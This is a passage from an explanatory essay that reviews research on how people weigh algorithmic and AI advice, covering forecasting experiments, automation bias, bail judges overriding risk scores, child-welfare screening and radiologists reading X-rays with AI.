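In a further experiment with 671 people, participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than another person's, but still too little. The algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to abandon their own guess almost entirely. They moved only 34% of the way toward the advice. Others received the estimate of one randomly chosen person, which deserved a weight of about 50%, and moved 24% of the way toward it, a smaller shortfall than with the algorithm.

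Logg and colleagues argue that their findings fit the earlier ones. Before seeing any results, participants in the 2015 studies preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's results, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, but less willing when the alternative is their own judgment, and even less willing after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Some apparent distrust of machines is overconfidence, which also affected fact-checkers in a later experiment with AI.

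Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals were less open to advice than the online group, giving little weight to it whatever its source. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals were less accurate than the online group when it came from an algorithm.

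Three events are too few to say much about how good the professionals' judgment was. For one of them, a question about sanctions over cyber attacks, the advice gave a 12% chance, and the event happened. If more of the advice had been this misleading, ignoring it would have looked wise. More generally, the professionals discounted advice whatever its source, so a warning to distrust AI would lead them to discount its advice even more.

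### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people weigh whether they think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise they preferred humans.

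The meta-analysis measures these preferences in standard deviations (*d*). The preference for AI was fairly small, at 0.27, and the preference for humans was larger, at 0.50. According to MIT Sloan's account of the work, coders rated the perceived capability of AI and the need for personalization in each context. Predicting sales was one task where people favoured AI.

Capability alone was not enough. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for each combination, after removing eight outliers:

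| How people see the task | Preference (*d*; positive favours AI) |
|---|---|
| AI more capable, no need for personal treatment | 0.27 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment needed | −0.43 |
| AI less capable, no need for personal treatment | −0.47 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment needed | −0.36 |

Individual studies varied widely around these averages. Even for the combination that favours AI, 80% of comparable results are likely to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would show a mild preference for humans. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 440 effect sizes from studies of consumers and found mild resistance to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). It argues that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

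An algorithm's perceived capability may have little to do with its real capability. In parole and mental health care, where many people would expect personal treatment, statistical formulas have usually done at least as well as clinicians. A general warning in such a field could reinforce a mistaken preference for human judgment. Both meta-analyses are about people's preferences, so they can't show whether people make better decisions.

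### Failures of a mostly reliable aid

Most of these experiments tested whether people would use good advice, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested what people do when a usually reliable aid fails. They compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. They reported that people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is early evidence that an imperfect tool can lower accuracy.

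Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. For half of them, an aid announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

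The report gives average scores for all 100 events and for the 88 that the aid handled correctly, so readers can calculate the average for the 12 failures.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid made people worse at handling its failures. On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. But the aid helped more on the other events than it hurt on these, so overall accuracy rose by five points. Participants with the aid also scored slightly above the 88 they would have scored by always following it.

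A ban would therefore have lowered accuracy in this experiment. It could still have been the safer choice if errors made when the aid failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as other errors, since the aid added 11.18 correct responses and lost 6.19. This is plausible in a cockpit, where the faults the computer misses might be more dangerous than those it catches.

Participants trusted the aid less than its reliability warranted, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%.

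In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and told others that they had to. A third group also had to verify the instructions, but first learned how people come to miss events that an aid doesn't announce and come to follow instructions that contradict their gauges. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

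The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second person made no reliable difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify. None of the remedies reduced the number of missed events. Explaining how people go wrong with such an aid was more useful here than a blanket instruction to check everything.

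### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, published in July 2026, reports five experiments in which the right answer was not on the screen, unlike in Skitka's study, where participants could have checked the aid against their instruments. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

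In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

When nothing was at stake, people without AI were correct 27.5% of the time and people with access were correct 9.2% of the time. The AI had not merely turned honest admissions of ignorance into bad guesses, because people with access also gave fewer correct answers. Some must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. They were also much more confident. One experiment asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. (The 75.9 is a confidence rating; no group came close to 75.9% accuracy.)

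The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left their pay unchanged if they declined. In the third set of experiments, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, the results were:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
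| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.27 to 4.53 of the six questions, and improved their accuracy. But they were still far too willing to answer. People with AI gave so many more wrong answers than right ones that they would have lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for people without it and nothing for anyone who declined every question. When AI answers appeared automatically, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, still only about half the level without AI.

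This case is about as favourable to a ban as possible. The researchers were testing how people respond to bad advice, not how accurate AI is. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest but were frequently right on the others. People might also stop saying "I don't know" when an AI is usually right, but that could be a sensible response to such an AI, which no one in these experiments had.

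A model that is accurate overall may still be almost always wrong on some subjects, and its confident answers give users little hint of which ones. If an organisation can identify such a subject, it has good reason to ban the tool there, which is a much narrower rule than banning AI for every task.

People deferred far more on the film questions than on the estimates in Logg and colleagues' 2019 experiments, where participants moved less than halfway towards an algorithm's advice. One likely reason is that participants in the 2019 experiments wrote down their own estimate first. Someone who has no idea what Agatha's hair looks like in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

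### Combinations of people and AI

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which, like *d*, is measured in standard deviations.

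People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On average, a ban on AI would have lowered performance in these experiments, but using only the better of the two would have beaten combining them.

The result depended on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though it still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.74). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

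| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |

A ban on AI advice would have lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and by nine on the bird images, even though the AI was less accurate than the participants on the birds. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, participants must have answered correctly on at least 63% of the images that the AI got wrong, so they were using its advice selectively. On the hotel reviews, they rejected more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones, and would have been four points more accurate if they had always followed its advice.

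Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible in the bird example, but the national security professionals and radiologists' errors in weighing AI show that skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at weighing advice. There is also a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI can do as well as they would alone by ignoring it, so any good use of its advice is a gain. When the AI is better, a person who ignores it does worse than the AI would alone.

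The type of task also mattered. In decisions among fixed options, which supplied about 85% of the effect sizes, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). For creating open-ended work, such as text or images, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

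Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and the systems tested date from before mid-2023. Stronger models will have since overtaken people on some tasks, which increases the harm done by a ban and by people overruling the AI badly. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people lost more than they gained by overruling the AI.

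## Bail judges and child-welfare screeners who can overrule a risk score

In the forecasting experiments, people who wrongly overruled an algorithm lost a small bonus at worst. Bail judges can also overrule an algorithm, but their decisions affect whether people go to jail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person until trial, jail them or set money bail, a sum they must deposit before they can leave. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to commit *pretrial misconduct*, meaning to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends.

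### How a score becomes a recommendation

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), which draws on interviews with 74 pretrial officers, public defenders and others, describes how a risk score usually leads to a recommendation. An officer adds up points for facts about the person and the charge. The total falls into a band, such as low, moderate or high risk. A chart then matches that band, sometimes together with the type of charge, to a recommendation to release or detain.

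McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions that Kentucky introduced in 2011. Another pending case added seven points, and past misdemeanour convictions added two. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

Which scores lead to which recommendation is a policy choice. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate risk bands, about 90% of cases. Judges had been granting it in 32% of cases. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the cutoff would have been 4 points instead of 14 if it had matched what judges were already doing.

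Judges can override these recommendations. In Kentucky, they only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". Pretrial officers also have discretion before the judge sees anything. In Virginia, they may override the recommendation if they explain why in writing, and they decide how to score unclear facts. One officer told Riley that he counts anyone who works 20 hours a week as employed, whatever their tax paperwork looks like.

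### Outcomes that nobody sees

To evaluate an override, researchers need to know what the defendant did after release, or would have done if released. They can observe this only for defendants the judge released. If a judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that prevented a crime.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what the researchers assumed about the people in jail.

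A judge may also override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, not because she disagrees about who is risky. The defendants she releases may then commit more misconduct even if she predicts misconduct as well as the algorithm does.

The researchers dealt with both problems by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. The method has three steps:

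1. Take everyone whose score is at or below some cutoff. Some judges release nearly all of these people, and others release fewer. Plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extend the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. This gives the misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases everybody up to that cutoff.
2. Repeat this for many cutoffs, to get a matching figure for each judge's release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is then up against an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores, so leniency can't explain the difference.
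3. Estimate how many judges had more misconduct than the matching algorithm and how many had less, allowing for luck in each judge's results.

The first step assumes that the trend continues beyond what most judges did. The researchers seldom had to extend it far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. They also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge, assuming first the best and then the worst about the remaining defendants. In both cases, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

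### What the judges' overrides did

The study covered 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

Misconduct among released defendants was higher for about 90% of the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rate. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of people at random, though the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

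On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers estimate that automated decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year and save about $2.8 million.

The judges may have done worse than chance at choosing whom to detain. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. The 9% estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that judges often detained the wrong people.

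The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, with smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64, so luck doesn't explain the differences between judges.

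Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest, to find out what set the better judges apart. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts that went into the score in much the same way. They also had similar experience, politics and demographics, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

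The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts the score left out. The weaker judges were tougher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult and on people about whom the pretrial officer had noted a particular concern, although both predict misconduct. They relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race.

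The weaker judges also became stricter in response to other people's crimes. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent offence committed on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, release rates fell but misconduct rates did not clearly improve.

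The researchers also built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts behind the score. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges beat their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Like the clinicians in the older research, the weaker judges gained nothing from intuition, while the better ones added something useful that the recorded facts didn't contain.

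### Whether the judges had other aims

Misconduct is a fair measure of the judges' decisions because the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also compared results by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge, in case judges were favouring one group. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

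These checks make the objection fairly weak here, but they can't rule out every other aim a judge might have. A judge who released a risky defendant because the defendant had young children at home would still look like a poor predictor. The objection is stronger at sentencing, where judges may legally pursue several aims, such as punishment and rehabilitation, and a risk score covers only some of them.

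People can also disagree about how bad it is to detain someone unnecessarily, which helps to explain why another trial had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation in each case. Seeing it made the judge agree with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but the judge's error rate did not change. Following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

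The two studies are compatible, because a score can rank people well and still lead to bad decisions if its cutoff is in the wrong place. Angelova and colleagues matched the algorithm's release rate to each judge's, so they tested how well the score ranks people by risk. The Wisconsin trial tested recommendations with a built-in cutoff, which was harsher than the judge's.

### Kentucky's recommendation and who takes the blame

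Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright could test this with Kentucky's 2011 law, which added a recommendation without changing how officers calculated risk levels. Judges could already hear whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. After the law took effect, they also heard that the state recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison.

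Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

Part of this rise may have come from the risk levels themselves, since discussing them was optional until the law made it compulsory. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from a "low risk" label on them.

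Her explanation is that once the legislature had recommended leniency, judges could share the blame for a bad outcome with it. Judges otherwise have a reason to be harsh, because people can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well.

Albright didn't measure blame directly, and judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid having to give a reason. Her summary for the Minneapolis Fed describes the effect more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions". Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) give the blame explanation some support. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, they found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to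 their earlier behavior.

More lenient bail doesn't necessarily mean fewer people in jail, since some of those released would have posted bail anyway. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief found that reforms built on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

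In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal reaches 18, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to close it.

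Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, which made some families' scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch. Most of the errors were small.

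Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the system labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' suspicions seem to have been well founded. Like the bail data, this evidence is incomplete because social workers visited only the families that screeners chose. When a score was too high but below the top range, screeners showed no clear sign of noticing.

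The screeners had several ways to notice the fault in the score. They heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct information. Many had also learned to read those records before the score existed, a skill that screeners hired later might not have. The system displayed only the score, without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing those facts might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

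The screeners' task was easier than the bail judges' in one respect. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a missing history of abuse reports is easy to confirm, since anyone can open the file and check. The bail judges usually decided before a hearing of less than five minutes, using the same report that contained the score. The Allegheny study doesn't show that screeners could beat a score that was working properly. Screeners weren't expected to follow the score every time, because they also considered what the caller said, recent investigations and the county's resources.

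### What "never defer" and "never override" would have done

A rule of "never defer to the score" would have left these officials to decide as they had before. In Allegheny County, that would probably have meant more fruitless investigations. Screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the county introduced the tool, but the share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes might explain part of that fall. In Dane County, the rule would not have measurably changed the judge's accuracy.

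Angelova and colleagues had no period without risk scores for comparison. Still, ignoring the score would have meant relying more on the judgment behind the overrides, which was usually worse than the score. Albright cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce jail populations by 42% without increasing crime.

The estimates from the mid-Atlantic city allow a direct comparison for the "never override" rule. The last column below is the release rate multiplied by the misconduct rate.

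| Policy | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83% | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| Follow every recommendation | 84.5% | 13.8% | 11.7 |
| Release everyone | 100% | 14.7% | 14.7 |

If judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released slightly more people and reduced misconduct by about a tenth. Releasing everyone would also have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would have increased total misconduct.

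The same rule would have done harm in the other two places. In Dane County, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. In Allegheny County, screeners would have had to investigate every family the fault had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, instead of the 57% they did investigate. They also could not have chosen to investigate families it had scored too low.

A "never override" rule would also preserve any unfairness in the score. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* reports that an algorithm tested on New York City data recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. But letting judges overrule the score does not reliably correct this. In the mid-Atlantic city, only about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm.

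Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm, but even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, they couldn't reliably say which ones. This makes it hard to let only the better judges override the algorithm, and most organisations have far fewer decisions to go on. They could more easily allow overrides only when the official can point to a relevant fact that the score missed or got wrong. The Allegheny screeners had such facts in the county's records. None of these studies tested limiting overrides in this way, and it would work only if officials had the time and access to check.

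## Radiologists reading images with and without AI

The Allegheny County screeners could catch a faulty score because they had information about the family that the score left out. Radiologists who use AI have less to check it against, because they and the AI get much of their evidence from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI agree, both may be responding to the same misleading shadow.

Radiology is easier to study than bail in one respect, because researchers can show the same X-ray to radiologists with and without AI and compare their answers, while a judge can't both release and detain the same defendant.

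### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system from chest X-rays. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

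For each possible finding, radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI's predictions were also probabilities. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The largest group, 159 radiologists, read X-rays from 15 patients under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. The Vietnamese radiologists read X-rays from each of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray changed when the AI's prediction was available.

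The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It did not use the clinical history. Before they started, the radiologists learned how accurate it had been in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

The researchers scored everyone against five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. A finding counted as present if the probabilities the specialists assigned to it averaged above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with expert opinion.

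The researchers compared the AI with each radiologist using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the AI's scored 0.88, so each set of estimates contained information the other lacked.

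The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were paying attention to it. But on average their answers came no closer to the specialists', and the AI made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4%.

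A hospital that banned this tool would therefore have lost no accuracy on average, even though most of its radiologists would have done better by copying the tool's answers.

### Two mistakes in using the AI's evidence

The average combines gains on some X-rays with losses on others. Seeing the AI's prediction helped radiologists when the AI gave a finding a probability close to zero, and hurt them when the probability was in the middle of the range. Too few X-rays had very high predicted probabilities to show much about those cases. Seeing the prediction also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, and hurt those who would otherwise have been confident that the finding was absent.

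Someone who weighs evidence correctly should not do worse, on average, after getting more of it, since they can always ignore what is useless. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combined the two sources:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading.

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. The right weights are *b* = 1 and *d* = 1 if the first term counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologists therefore under-relied on the AI, giving its evidence about a quarter of the right weight.

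Giving the AI's output too little weight can't explain why the AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who adjusts an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer than one who doesn't adjust it at all.

The harm came from the other mistake, the double counting that Amin and colleagues modelled, in which people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose that 200 out of 2,000 patients have a certain lung condition. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on a patient's X-ray, and the AI reports a 25% probability of the condition. In this invented example, the hospital's records look like this:

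| Patients | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a patch | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| AI reports 25% | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Both | 20 | 30 | 40% |

From her own reading, the radiologist estimates a 50% probability that the patient is ill. She then sees the AI's prediction of 25%, which is well above the usual 10%, and takes it as more evidence of illness. Among all patients, a prediction of 25% is three times as common in those with the condition (30 of 200) as in those without it (90 of 1,800). If the prediction were independent of what she saw, it would triple the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, and her estimate should rise to 75%.

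The right answer is 40%. Among patients with a patch, a prediction of 25% is less common in the ill (20 of 100) than in the healthy (30 of 100), so this prediction should have lowered her estimate. She raised it because she counted the patch twice, once in her own reading and again in the AI's prediction.

If she also gives the AI only 0.26 of the proper weight, her estimate rises to about 57% instead of 75%. The error is smaller, but 57% is still further from 40% than the 50% she started with.

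The real radiologists made errors of this kind. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The researchers sorted the readings by what treating the AI's evidence as independent would do to them:

| Effect of treating the evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' answer |
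|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The distances are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change is an improvement. Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel out, so the AI had no average effect even though it performed better than most radiologists.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reject the alternative explanation that radiologists feared being sued for a missed finding and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them.

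A general instruction about trust would not correct the double counting. Warning radiologists to distrust the AI would lead them to give it even less weight, so they would lose some of the benefit they get when it is confident. Encouraging them to trust it more would help with those X-rays, but the radiologist in the example would move from 57% towards 75%. She needs to know how often patients have the condition when she sees a patch and the AI reports 25%, which she can learn only from records of both.

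A hospital could use such records to build a formula that combines the radiologist's estimate with the AI's, much as Meehl's followers proposed turning clinicians' impressions into ratings. But Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists might report different probabilities if they knew a formula would combine them with the AI's.

### Dividing the X-rays

If radiologists can't combine the evidence well, a hospital can decide who reads each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to calculate whether the best choice was the radiologist alone, the AI alone or the radiologist with AI. They assumed that the radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and the AI's cost nothing.

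When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists did better with its prediction than without it, but the AI alone did better still, and without the cost of a radiologist. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them less accurate. A radiologist with AI was therefore the best choice for few X-rays.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without AI. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors and saved about $4.90 of the $10 per patient.

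This division bans AI advice only for the X-rays on which the AI is uncertain. If radiologists could combine the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in far more cases. Even then, if a missed finding costs $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's opinion would not change the decision.

The researchers calculated these results from readings they already had. A radiologist who receives only the cases the AI is unsure about may guess why they were sent and read them differently. A fact-checking experiment has since tested selective automation directly.

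Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's four researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have also written a commentary that argues for dividing the work between radiologists and AI. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they suggest splitting up either the cases or the steps within each case. For example, the AI could gather the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. Rajpurkar co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the question.

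CheXpert is an academic model from 2019, and a better classifier would change the figures. It would probably be right more often when it was confident, so more cases should go to the AI alone, and radiologists who gave it a quarter of its proper weight would lose more. But it would still use the same image as the radiologists, so they would still risk counting the same evidence twice.

The specialists' opinions are also an imperfect standard. They could see the clinical history, which CheXpert couldn't, so the test was harder for the AI. If the AI had noticed something that all five specialists missed, the researchers would have counted it as an error. The main results held when the researchers changed how they built the standard and when they used only the cases on which the specialists leaned clearly one way. They had no better standard because many chest conditions have no definitive test,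 and doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In another experiment, radiologists made the opposite mistake. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

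| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists accepted many of the wrong suggestions but still scored below 70%, because they also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion.

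The experiment compared correct AI suggestions with incorrect ones, so it can't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. A ban would have helped the inexperienced group only if they would have scored more than about 62% alone, which is quite possible, since the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time.

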